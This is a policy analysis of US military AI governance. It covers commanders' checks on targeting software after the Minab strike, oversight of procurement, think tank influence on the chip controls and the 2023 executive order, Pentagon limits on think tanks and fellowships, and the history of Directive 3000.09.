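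The commander should first ask whether anyone has tested the system in a place like this. Image recognition often fails outside the conditions it was trained on. CSET gives the example of a model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston, which might do badly in Germany or Russia. A system trained on desert depots could mistake ordinary cargo in a port for missile containers. The commander should also ask whether the software has spotted something already there or is predicting what the enemy will do next. A prediction about human behavior deserves much more doubt, since no physical law governs it and data on past wars are scarce.

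The evidence itself may also be weak. Several reports may all come from one sensor, or the enemy may have staged the scene. If the newest photograph is five years old, the commander can learn almost nothing from a high confidence score about what the warehouse holds today.

Finally, the officer at the screen may have two minutes for this target and 50 more waiting. A language model might add a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached the recommendation. The researchers cite evidence that such explanations make people more likely to accept wrong advice. A commander with doubts on any of these points could order a new photograph, or let the software suggest places to look but not targets to strike.

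CSET wants to turn this kind of caution into routine. Its researchers recommend that:

- commanders set conditions for using a system and withdraw permission when circumstances change;
- operators train on the system, and those involved in lethal decisions pass an exam;
- units undergo frequent recertification;
- each unit has an officer responsible for the safe use of AI;
- the armed forces record errors in a central database and consider publishing some of them.

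The Navy already does something similar with the Close-In Weapon System, a ship's gun that can fire on its own. Crews switch on its automatic mode only under strict conditions.

The advice draws on research into automation and a survey of products that companies and agencies advertise. The researchers did not know exactly how those products work, so the paper is better at warning of general dangers than at judging Maven. Even so, ten months before outdated data apparently led to the strike on Minab, they told commanders to ask how often a system's data is updated. They were asking mainly about training data, whereas the record of the school was information that the military fed into its targeting process, so a commander would have had to ask about both.

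Conditions like these depend on commanders restraining themselves when they are most rushed. If CNN's sources are right, the targeting staff had already received the sort of warning CSET wants and ignored it. CSET's best reply is probably recertification combined with records of how units use the software. Someone outside the targeting team could then notice that the team was skipping checks, though this might prevent a second mistake more easily than the first.

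Others want limits written into law. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers and exceptions for urgent defense. That delay might help a person stop a weapon that had picked the wrong vehicle, but it would not have helped at Minab, where the error was apparently already on the target list.

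The framework may also age quickly, because CSET's questions assume that a person reads a recommendation and then decides. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), which CNAS republished, forecasts that armed forces will adopt AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, over the next few years.

### Oversight of purchases and contractors

The Brennan Center for Justice, at New York University's law school, calls itself "part think tank, part advocacy group". Its report *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) uses contract data, public records and interviews to examine what the Pentagon is buying and from whom. The report finds that contracts for companies that specialize in AI have grown very quickly since 2020, with Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril in the lead. It also finds that leaders of such companies increasingly help shape policy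 on how the Pentagon buys, tests and oversees their products.

By one estimate, AI-related programs for autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence could cost more than $75 billion. The figure is loose because it appears to combine money Congress has approved with spending plans and the upper limits of contracts. One such contract, worth up to $22 billion, was with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets. It never produced an effective prototype, and the Army later reassigned it to Anduril. A more precise figure is available for the Maven Smart System, on which the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, almost three times its original budget.

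Toh and Ayoub's main concern is that the Pentagon may not be able to tell whether the AI systems it buys work. Companies own many of the systems, so the Pentagon may lack the data it needs to monitor them, and it keeps its lists of AI systems secret. It has also cut back weapons testing and its work on assessing harm to civilians. Toh and Ayoub want rules and independent checks at every stage, from purchase and training to use in the field. ARI similarly proposes that Congress require AI systems to demonstrate qualities such as robustness before the Pentagon can buy them.

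Pricing raises similar concerns. The Pentagon's inspector general has issued more than 20 reports since 1998 on contractors that overcharged, according to Lawfare. Weaker purchasing rules would also make it harder to judge what AI is good for.

The industry answers that the rules are already too heavy. Toh and Ayoub quote Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, who says the West "has empirically lost deterrence" against China because of regulation and bureaucracy. Steckler gives the more concrete example of Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI center, who went to a House subcommittee to discuss the center's funding. Members demanded an account of every line, and Shanahan left feeling "punched in the face for 30 minutes". A new office meant to experiment can't say in advance what each dollar will buy.

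Toh and Ayoub reply that weak checks waste time and money too. Besides the headsets, they cite American startups' drones in Ukraine, which made errors, were hard to repair and failed against fairly basic jamming. This is a good argument for checking large contracts closely, but a weaker one for small trials, where the Pentagon could afford to let many fail.

Stricter purchasing rules would probably not have saved the school, because the outdated record came from the government's own intelligence agency. But they could have made it easier to settle the argument afterwards. A contract could require that Maven keep a full log and that independent investigators have access to it. The investigators could then see whether the system had ranked the school as a target, how old the record was and whether anyone had opened a warning. The Pentagon may already have such logs, but outsiders can't check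 Palantir's statement without seeing them.

### Rules tied to how models behave

Some AI researchers think all this advice misses a technical problem. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that labels such as "human in the loop" are a poor guide to how dangerous a system is, because automation bias can turn human approval into a formality. Most of these researchers work at Harvard, and Lushenko teaches at the US Army War College.

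The researchers would apply extra oversight to any system that meets two conditions. First, it needs machine learning to function, which brings risks such as misidentified targets or worse performance in unfamiliar places. Second, machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, whether or not a human has the final say. This would in effect expand the definition of autonomous weapons to include some advisory software. Their list of 26 examples includes Maven, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover.

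A system that met both conditions would have to pass tests designed for its task, including tests in situations unlike those it was trained on. Its users would keep monitoring it after deployment and audit its failures. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the directive calls for a new review after a substantial update but never defines "substantial". That gap matters more with language models, which suppliers replace every few months. The researchers want a voluntary international body to write and keep revising the standards, an arrangement they consider more flexible than a treaty. They would also ban AI from nuclear launch decisions and from giving orders to soldiers. To protect civilian AI research, they recommend keeping it separate from military work and clarifying when civilian data centers and models become lawful targets.

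The case rests on published studies and public information about the 26 systems, with no new experiments. The researchers leave it to the future standards body to decide what score a targeting system should reach. They reject "meaningful human control", the standard many campaigners favor, because nobody can measure it, but then recommend that command decisions stay under it.

A test can be worth running even if it doesn't predict every failure. On one benchmark that Kane and Chaudhry cite, leading models gave made-up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions, a range wide enough to affect which model a buyer should choose. Skeptics can still reasonably doubt that any test will resemble a war, because enemies try to deceive sensors. Even friendly troops can deceive them, and Steckler recalls US Marines who fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. Simmons-Edler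 and colleagues rely on monitoring in the field to catch what the tests miss. Governments may also refuse to share what they know about their weapons, so they sensibly suggest that each government could test its own systems against common standards without revealing the details.

Before the war, testers could have given Maven old target records that newer images or public websites contradicted, and counted how often it flagged the conflict. This test would have been inexpensive and directly relevant to Minab. Testing Claude alone could have missed the problem, since a model can't flag a note that never reaches it. The test would need to include the databases and the people who use them, which is close to CSET's advice to evaluate people and software as a single system.

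### What an AI lead is worth

Much of the pressure to adopt AI quickly comes from the belief that the United States is in a race with China. In CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published in September 2026, Andrew Lohn argues that a lead in developing and deploying AI does not guarantee a military benefit, because either of two further steps can fail. The AI must first give its owner a specific advantage over an opponent. The owner then needs a plan for turning that advantage into victory while the opponent tries to prevent it.

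Lohn examines eight kinds of advantage, with examples from fields such as chess, finance and cybersecurity. AI's contribution can be decisive, substantial, negligible or harmful, depending on the use. He expects few decisive cases, because other bottlenecks remain, opponents adapt, and a lead in AI may be small and brief. He also describes six kinds of plan. The United States has mostly pursued dominance, which means being strong enough to impose its will, and denial, which includes export controls on chips. Another is cooperation, in which countries share the gains.

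The campaign in Iran fits this argument. Maven made targeting much faster, but Steckler writes that the bombing "has struggled to produce favorable strategic or operational outcomes", and he compares the count of targets to the counts of sorties and bombs in Vietnam. The war is only a rough test, since its aims or Iran's response may explain the result better than AI does. Lohn's argument also doesn't remove Steckler's main worry, that a military well behind in AI could lose a war with China, even if a lead might not be enough to win one.

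## Staff moves, fellowships and meetings with officials

Few generals or senators have time for a long report on targeting software, so much of what research groups know reaches government through people. Analysts take government jobs, foundations pay for specialists to work in congressional offices, and colonels spend a year at a think tank before they return to their service. Appointments are easier to trace than the effects of a report because they have dates and titles. They are also easy to misread, because administrations tend to hire people who already agree with them, and a new official's ideas may have been accepted before the official arrived.

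### From CSET to the White House

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, worked on the risk of human extinction at Oxford before he joined IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organization, in 2009. He managed a forecasting program there and eventually became its director. In 2018 Congress appointed him to a national commission on AI, and CSET opened under him in January 2019. He moved to the White House in March 2021, where he held three posts in technology and national security at once. He left in June 2022 and took over RAND on July 5.

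Several of his CSET colleagues also joined the Biden administration. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow, became senior director for technology on the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and defense policy. Saif Khan, who had written much of CSET's early work on computer chips, became a director on the same staff and later advised the commerce secretary. Ben Buchanan, who had led CSET's research on AI and cybersecurity, later became the White House's special adviser on AI. Andrew Imbrie advised the US mission to the United Nations.

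CSET had many appointments for a center that was two years old when Biden took office. Its papers may have helped its people get these jobs, but earlier careers like Matheny's at IARPA also helped. The moves also left CSET with former colleagues in government who knew its work and could quickly judge whether to trust it, which gave its papers an advantage over equally good ones by people those officials didn't know. Other groups have similar ties. Paul Scharre of CNAS and Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania both worked on the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons while in government.

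### The chip controls of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Of the decisions CSET may have influenced, this one has mattered most for military AI. It also suits process tracing, which tests a claim of influence by following documents, people and dates from an idea to a decision. If CSET influenced the rule, the rule's main ideas should have appeared in its papers before the government adopted them, and its former staff should have held posts that gave them a say in the decision. The rule should also resemble the papers in ways that other causes can't easily explain.

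The rule required a license to sell China any chip above a set level of computing power and communication speed, which covered Nvidia's best AI chips. It also restricted equipment for making advanced chips, and Americans needed a license to help Chinese factories produce them. Commerce gave a largely military reason, saying that China used such chips to develop weapons and improve the "speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics".

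CSET's researchers had already written about much of this. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Brookings, 2020), Khan and Carrick Flynn argued that the United States and a few allies controlled the machines China needed to make advanced chips, and should restrict their sale. China would then have to keep importing chips, and the exporters could refuse to sell them for the most harmful uses. In June 2022 Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu published *Silicon Twist*, a CSET study of 97 AI chips in the PLA's purchase records from 2020. American companies had designed nearly all of them. The PLA bought through intermediaries, which suggested that it could get around a ban on sales to named military buyers.

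The staff moves are also consistent with influence on the rule. Chhabra had co-edited the Brookings series that included Khan and Flynn's paper, and he and Khan then worked on technology policy at the National Security Council. Matheny had left the White House about four months before the rule came out, but he could still have contributed, since a rule this complex takes months to prepare.

The restrictions on equipment closely follow what Khan and Flynn wanted, but those on chips go further. They cover the whole country, whereas in their 2020 paper Khan and Flynn wanted China to remain a customer for most purposes. Khan may have changed his mind, perhaps because of evidence like that in *Silicon Twist*, or somebody else in government may have wanted the wider ban.

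Plenty of other people might have done so. Most parts of the October rule had a precedent, although the earlier measures had mostly targeted particular organizations. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from supplying processors to Chinese supercomputer centers that it linked to nuclear weapons research. From 2018 the Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. In 2020 it cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology and blacklisted SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. The Biden administration blacklisted seven Chinese supercomputing organizations in April 2021. Even the nationwide limit on chips was a few weeks old when the rule came out, since Commerce had written to Nvidia and AMD in August to restrict sales of their best AI chips.

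The national commission on AI had also called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2021. Matheny was a commissioner, so its recommendation cannot be counted as independent support for CSET's idea.

A rule of some kind would probably have come without CSET. CSET more likely contributed to the rule's design, especially the focus on equipment that only a few countries make, and to the supply of officials who understood the industry well enough to write such a rule. Three weeks before the rule, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Open Philanthropy was wary of officials' focus on technological superiority, and this aim certainly wasn't what it had hoped for from CSET.

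Drafts and internal memos could show who proposed what. Most of those from the White House will stay closed for years, because by law the public cannot request Biden's presidential records until January 2030. Alan Estevez, whose Commerce bureau issued the rule, could presumably say more. He now advises CSET, so it could ask him, though it would not be a neutral judge of his answer.

### Fellows whom donors pay

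Donors can also place people in government offices without a presidential appointment. Fortune (2023) summarized a Politico investigation from October of that year, which found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in important congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places such fellows with Open Philanthropy's money, was the main target of the criticism that followed. Its founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had been a researcher at CSET, and Matheny had served on its board.

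Critics cited by Politico feared that the fellows would turn Congress toward the long-term dangers of AI at the expense of present ones. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls the arrangement itself a conflict of interest. He says in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that the AI industry was putting its own staffers in Congress, where they might write the laws that govern it. Horizon answered that its program was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for their views.

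Stretton's wording is loose, since Open Philanthropy was a foundation and not an AI company, though critics also pointed to its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon's reply is incomplete. A program that never asks about opinions can still attract mostly people who share its funder's worries, because they are the ones who hear about it and want the job. On the other hand, a member of Congress who accepts a fellow is free to ignore the fellow's advice, and many offices have nobody else who understands the subject. The dispute did little to settle whether any fellow changed a bill.

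The longer-term effect may be larger. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, every fellow who had completed the program stayed in policy or public service afterwards. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, cites this as a reason to fund Horizon. A critic could cite it as evidence that one foundation is building a lasting network of officials.

### RAND and the 2023 order on AI

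In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped write President Biden's October 30 executive order on AI. The most detailed public attack came nine months later in a letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz focused mainly on Section 4 of the order, which required companies to tell the government about the powerful models they were training and the results of safety tests.

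The letter says Matheny acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND was assisting the White House. Cruz cites Politico as reporting that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in Section 4. He adds that the order contains all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, made to a Senate subcommittee on September 19.

RAND played down its part in the order. According to Cruz, a spokesperson said that RAND had offered initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports another reply, that RAND exists to do research and share it. RAND has also said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements are compatible with Politico's report, because RAND could have sent its recommendations as draft text written by someone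 other than Matheny.

This is better evidence of influence than anything in the chip case. RAND admits that it gave advice, reporters described actual drafts, and the order appeared soon afterwards with similar contents. The match with Alstott's testimony adds less than Cruz suggests, because the hearing was only six weeks before Biden signed the order. By then, RAND may already have sent the same ideas to the White House or known what the White House was planning.

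Cruz also thought the funding explained RAND's advice. Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records that most of it came in a single gift of $10.5 million in October, for Matheny to spend as he saw fit. Biden signed the order that same month, so the gift can hardly have paid for much of the drafting, although a grant from that April could have. A further gift of $2.5 million went partly to a technology policy training program at RAND. In *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024*, the foundation, which had earlier funded CSET under Matheny, says it was impressed by his record at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House.

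Some of the letter is wrong. It calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, when most of its money came from a Facebook fortune. It also describes Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, though he had left in December 2023. But he was a member while RAND was advising the White House on rules that would bind Anthropic, and a senator could fairly ask about that.

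The influence did not last, because Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. RAND researchers had warned in an April 2024 paper, which Cruz quotes against them, that a new president could overturn the order, and had suggested that Congress consider permanent laws.

### The Pentagon stops attending

The Trump administration also cut back everyday contact between officials and researchers. In July 2025 the Pentagon withdrew its speakers from the Aspen Security Forum, an annual conference in Colorado, one day before it began. Kingsley Wilson, the Pentagon's press secretary, complained that the organizers had invited former officials who were "architects of chaos abroad and failure at home", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon pulls speakers from Aspen Security Forum day before event* (2025). The forum had hosted former officials of both parties, including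 some from Trump's first term.

A wider ban followed within days. Fox News' *Pentagon freezes out DC think tanks* reported that the Pentagon had suspended participation in all think tank events until further notice. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the public affairs office would vet every event officials were invited to. He wanted to keep the Pentagon from "lending its name and credibility" to organizations whose events ran counter to the administration's values. Wilson said more bluntly that no official would attend events by "America Last" organizations that promoted globalism and hatred of the president. *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events* (Bertuca, 2025) described the policy as vetting for political alignment with the administration, which seems a fair summary of both statements.

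According to Axios' *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy*, these events let generals and program managers explain their plans and give researchers and contractors time with people who are otherwise hard to reach. Price Floyd, a former Pentagon head of public affairs, thought officials were going to "shoot themselves in the foot" because fewer people would hear their message. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings told The Washington Times (2025) that think tank moderators, who are usually friendly but sometimes skeptical, draw out exchanges that nobody could script. Jim Townsend of CNAS added that they help explain officials' statements to the press.

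Still, officials seldom change course at public panels. The ban probably harmed research more than influence, because analysts who already lack access to classified material lost a chance to question the people who have it. Private meetings matter more for influence, and it was unclear how much the new policy affected them. Axios reported that Pentagon officials were themselves confused about which rules applied to whom.

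The vetting soon reached beyond think tanks. Army leaders pulled out of a conference organized by the trade publication Defense News. The Army said the Pentagon's public affairs office had disapproved their attendance (Inside Defense, *Army officials pull out of Defense News conference after 'disapproval' from OSD*). The services had often made such decisions themselves. The Washington Times (2026) reported the following April that the policy had centralized some of that power, so a research group with close contacts in the Army could no longer rely on them to accept an invitation.

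Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth strengthened the limits on outside speaking in a September 2025 memo. The memo said past engagements had "tended to canalize toward certain types of institutions", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). He had a point, since a small circle of Washington groups, many with the same funders, had long enjoyed most of this access. But vetting hosts for their politics is an odd way to hear from a wider range of people, when the department could have added invitations from elsewhere.

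### Ninety-three canceled fellowships

For decades the armed services have sent some promising senior officers to spend a year at a university or think tank instead of a war college. The officers do research and take graduate classes, and their hosts gain a colleague who knows how the military works. The officers can't share secrets, but they can tell analysts which questions about targeting software are worth asking.

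On February 27, 2026, Hegseth canceled 93 of these fellowships at 22 institutions, starting with the 2026–2027 academic year. The Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026) lists them all. Harvard lost the most, with 21. The Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies lost 11, MIT seven and Carnegie Mellon five. Georgetown lost six, though the list does not say which parts of the university hosted them, so CSET may have lost none. Seven Washington think tanks lost 15 places between them:

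| Think tank | Canceled fellowships |
|---|---|
| CSIS | 4 |
| Atlantic Council | 2 |
| Brookings | 2 |
| CNAS | 2 |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2 |
| New America | 2 |
| Stimson Center | 1 |

The Department of War's official reason, given in the memo, is that it wants to stop supporting institutions that don't make officers better at fighting wars or that work against the values in their oath. In a video that day, Hegseth said the programs promoted "wokeness and weakness", according to *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ’03 Axes Military Fellowship at ‘Elite Colleges’* (Blackman, 2026) in Princeton's alumni magazine. The memo gives no evidence about what the fellows had studied or how they performed afterwards, so readers can't tell whether the programs had failed by the department's own standard.

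An attachment names 21 possible replacements, none of them think tanks. Three are military colleges, three are government-run centers, and 15 are civilian universities such as Liberty, Hillsdale, Michigan and Arizona State. The replacements had to have graduate programs in national security, international affairs or public policy. They also had to show "intellectual freedom", few relationships with adversaries and "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department". The last requirement conflicts with intellectual freedom, because a university whose professors are free to write what they like can't promise that they won't criticize the Pentagon. Read strictly, it would penalize institutions that take intellectual freedom seriously.

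The rule about adversaries is easier to defend. CSET's work on Chinese universities gives the Pentagon reason to care about foreign partnerships, and Michigan had ended one before the university appeared on the list. But concern about such partnerships hardly explains why CNAS lost its two fellows, since CNAS works on how the United States can stay ahead of China.

Critics mostly argued that the military would lose more than the universities. In NOTUS's *Hegseth’s Turn on Elite Universities Has Confused Service Members*, Carrie Lee, who used to teach at a senior military college, said that the Pentagon was cutting itself off from a major source of research "just as it's leaning into artificial intelligence". Lindsey Tepe of the American Council on Education, which represents more than a thousand colleges, worried about politics in officer training. One serving officer, who asked not to be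 named, feared that the cuts would spread to programs that people had planned their family lives around. Jacob Shapiro, a professor at Princeton, told Blackman that the university's single fellow each year brought an important perspective to discussions.

The fellows are few compared with the whole military education system, as NOTUS notes, and an officer at Carnegie Mellon would not necessarily have studied AI. But the services choose fellows partly because they expect to promote them, so a year at CSIS or MIT could shape a general's contacts for a decade or two. The effects of the loss will therefore be slow to appear and very hard to measure.

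### Who kept access

Some universities gained from the change. In July 2026 the Pentagon chose the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Virginia Tech as its first new hosts, according to NOTUS's *Hegseth Picks New DOD University Partners After Dumping Ivy League Schools*. UNC-Chapel Hill (2026) expects its fellows to contribute to work on AI, among other subjects. Pepperdine University will take officers starting in the 2027–2028 academic year, at an institute under Kiron Skinner, a former State Department and Pentagon official. Anthony Tata, the Pentagon's head of personnel, said in the Pepperdine announcement that such partners share the department's "commitment to the warrior ethos". These universities can offer serious teaching, and Virginia Tech is strong in engineering, but they will need time to build the specialized staff on military AI that CSIS and CNAS already have.

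The older groups kept some connections. RAND, CNA and IDA still run research centers for the Pentagon, and its officials have to meet the centers' analysts to approve and use their work. The ban on events also did not apply to Congress, so CSET could still host the chairman of the House committee on China. Hegseth himself attended the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army in October 2026, where the head of a new Pentagon office for unmanned systems spoke. The association's meetings bring the Army together with its suppliers, and they evidently pass the test more easily than the Aspen forum did.

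People also still move from think tanks into government. Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's policy chief in April 2025, had co-founded a small think tank, the Marathon Initiative, and had earlier directed the defense program at CNAS. *The Pentagon’s Think Tank Ban Marks a Restructure, not a Severance*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research group, argues that the administration was redistributing influence according to loyalty. Colby's appointment supports this in part, since it suggests that an analyst's own views counted for more than a former employer's reputation.

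The vetting policy was still shaping decisions in April 2026, and the Pentagon has since added further restrictions. On November 9 Hegseth issued 33 directives for the military's own colleges, which were to take effect at once, according to Fletcher's *Hegseth to cut civilians from military service colleges, wants focus on 'victory'* (2026). New civilian faculty will get three-year contracts in place of tenure, according to Newsroom America's *Hegseth Orders Sweeping Overhaul of Military Education to Refocus on Combat Lethality* (2026). Teachers at these colleges also write about military AI, and a scholar whose contract is about to expire may be less willing to criticize a weapon program. The directives also require more wargames, so the colleges may produce more wargaming research even as they become less independent.

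Later that month Hegseth signed a classified memo that limits informal contact with Canadian personnel, including at conferences and think tank events. Slayton (2026), in *Pentagon moves to limit social activities with Canadian troops*, compares the memo to the earlier curbs on universities and think tanks. The College Fix's *War Department cuts ties with Brown over DEI, ‘ideological’ concerns* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had cut further ties with Brown University, which had already lost four fellowships in February. Brown disputed the Pentagon's description of its relationship with the Naval War College and hoped that partnerships would resume.

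A White House order from the same month could matter more to the groups that still have Pentagon contracts. Wakeman (2026) reports in *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress* that companies must tell the administration when Congress asks them for information. They must also withhold whatever the administration considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts. RAND, CNA and IDA are nonprofits, but they are also government contractors. If the order covers them, the analysts with the best access to weapon programs will find it harder to tell Congress what they know.

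## The Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons

Researchers' contribution to policy is unusually easy to see in Directive 3000.09, because its text is public and two of the best-known scholars in the field worked on it. Paul Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted it in 2012, and he later joined CNAS. Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania ran the office responsible for it when the Pentagon revised it in 2023. When President Trump ordered another update in June 2026, both men could only comment from outside the Pentagon.

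### The 2012 text

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. It dealt more with accidents than with the ethics of letting machines kill, and was meant to reduce the chance that a weapon would attack something its operators had not intended. The possible causes it listed included human error, coding errors, lost communications and enemy hacking, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

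The directive's best-known rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate". In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting. A ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile leaves less time for human judgment than a drone that searches for trucks. The rule doesn't require a person to approve each shot, though the rival standard of "meaningful human control" might. A commander could presumably satisfy the Pentagon's rule by deciding where, when and against what to release a weapon.

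The directive also required realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A weapon had to complete its attack within the time its commander intended, and if it couldn't, it had to stop or request further instructions from the operator.

Most new autonomous weapons also needed approval from the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before troops received them. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, were exempt. So were supervised weapons that defended a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack, provided they did not select people as targets. The Patriot and Aegis air defense systems could therefore keep operating as usual without a special review.

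Scharre was working for the Pentagon when he led the drafting, so this is not an example of a think tank persuading the Pentagon. Outsiders cannot easily tell what research his group had read. Knowledge passed more clearly from the Pentagon to CNAS, which gained an analyst who knew the policy from drafting it.

### What changed in 2023

The revised directive took effect on January 25, 2023. Horowitz told reporters that the timing was determined by a requirement that the Department of Defense reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, according to Breaking Defense. He called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". The department's announcement, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, stressed the Pentagon's wish to be "a transparent global leader" on military AI. Both explanations could be true, but Horowitz's is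 more useful for tracing influence, because the deadline would have forced a decision in 2022 or 2023 whatever researchers had been publishing.

The table compares the two versions, using the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) and *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), a clause-by-clause commentary that CNAS published two weeks later.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
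| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels" | Same wording |
| What tests must do | "Ensure" that weapons work as intended | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions |
| Changes to an approved weapon | Unclear when they need a new review | New review if the algorithms, mission, setting, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially |
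| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from review | Only with people on the spot | Also remote weapons in a network, and those that defend uncrewed vehicles |
| Getting a weapon into the review | No required check during purchasing | Programs must document why a weapon is exempt |

The revision tightened some rules and loosened others. Scharre concluded from the new limit on area that the Pentagon could not field an autonomous weapon that roams without limits on place or time. But the Pentagon could now put a supervised weapon like Aegis on an uncrewed ship without senior approval, even though nobody aboard could switch it off by hand if it malfunctioned. Scharre also noted that this exemption, unlike the one for crewed ships, isn't restricted to local defense against sudden or massed attacks. This may be the most important change in the revision for a navy that plans to buy many uncrewed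 vessels.

Much of the rest clearly came from inside the department. The Pentagon had split its acquisition office in two in 2018, adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and published a strategy for responsible AI in 2022, and the revised directive had to fit all three. The limit on area is more likely to have come from outside, since Scharre does not link it to any earlier Pentagon document, though he gives no other origin for it either.

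Horowitz's own research is also hard to find in the text. His survey experiment on automation bias came out that same year. The directive does address how operators work with machines, calling for clear displays, feedback on the system's status and simple ways to turn functions on and off. Scharre does not identify this passage as a significant change, so it was probably there in some form before Horowitz arrived.

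### Explaining the revision to the public

Horowitz said one aim of the update was to create a common understanding of the directive inside and outside the Pentagon, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023). He acknowledged that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon or apply to laboratory research or early experiments, the stage that the most advanced autonomous weapons had reached at the time.

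Outside researchers explained much of the rest. The legal site Lawfare published a short notice, *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive* (Emmons 2023), within two days. Scharre reprinted the directive with his comments between the clauses and linked to a side-by-side comparison with the old version. Readers could see from these that "sufficient confidence" was a softer requirement than "ensure", which the Pentagon had little reason to publicize. Scharre had led the original drafting group, so he wasn't a neutral judge of a text that kept his group's main phrase, but he pointed out where the new version was weaker.

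Scharre was also guessing in places, because he had worked inside the department in 2012 but was outside it by the time of the revision. The revision told the policy office to issue guidance on how to carry out reviews, and he thought it "safe to assume" that people in the department had wanted such help.

He wrote that any weapon with an autonomous mode must now go through review, and named Patriot and Aegis as systems with varying levels of autonomy. Taken alone, this comment could mislead readers, because the exemption for supervised defense still covers such systems when they protect crewed ships and staffed bases from incoming missiles and aircraft.

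### The order of June 2026

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. It does not specify which clauses should change. The update must follow the memorandum's general policy, which calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also for rigorous testing and systems that people can monitor and correct. Drafters could therefore cite the policy either to weaken the senior review or to keep it.

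The order followed a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes and labeled the company a risk to its supply chain. The Pentagon's own rules matter more if suppliers can't set such limits.

Readers disagreed about how much the memorandum would change. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, described it as ordering a sweeping revision of the Biden administration's guardrails. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, titled its 2026 piece *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*. Horowitz, however, saw more continuity than change in the memorandum. He wrote *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*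 (Nguyen and Horowitz) for the Council on Foreign Relations with Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official. He said that an update to the directive was already expected and that a version the public could follow more easily might help. He was less sure that anyone would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI.

Two statements in a NOTUS article that month support his point about clarity. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and its review process exists so that senior officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets on their own. The article also says that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI. That is true of AI outside weapon systems, but the 2023 version applies the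 Pentagon's AI principles to AI in weapons and requires the Pentagon's AI office to issue guidance on testing it.

### Should the directive cover software?

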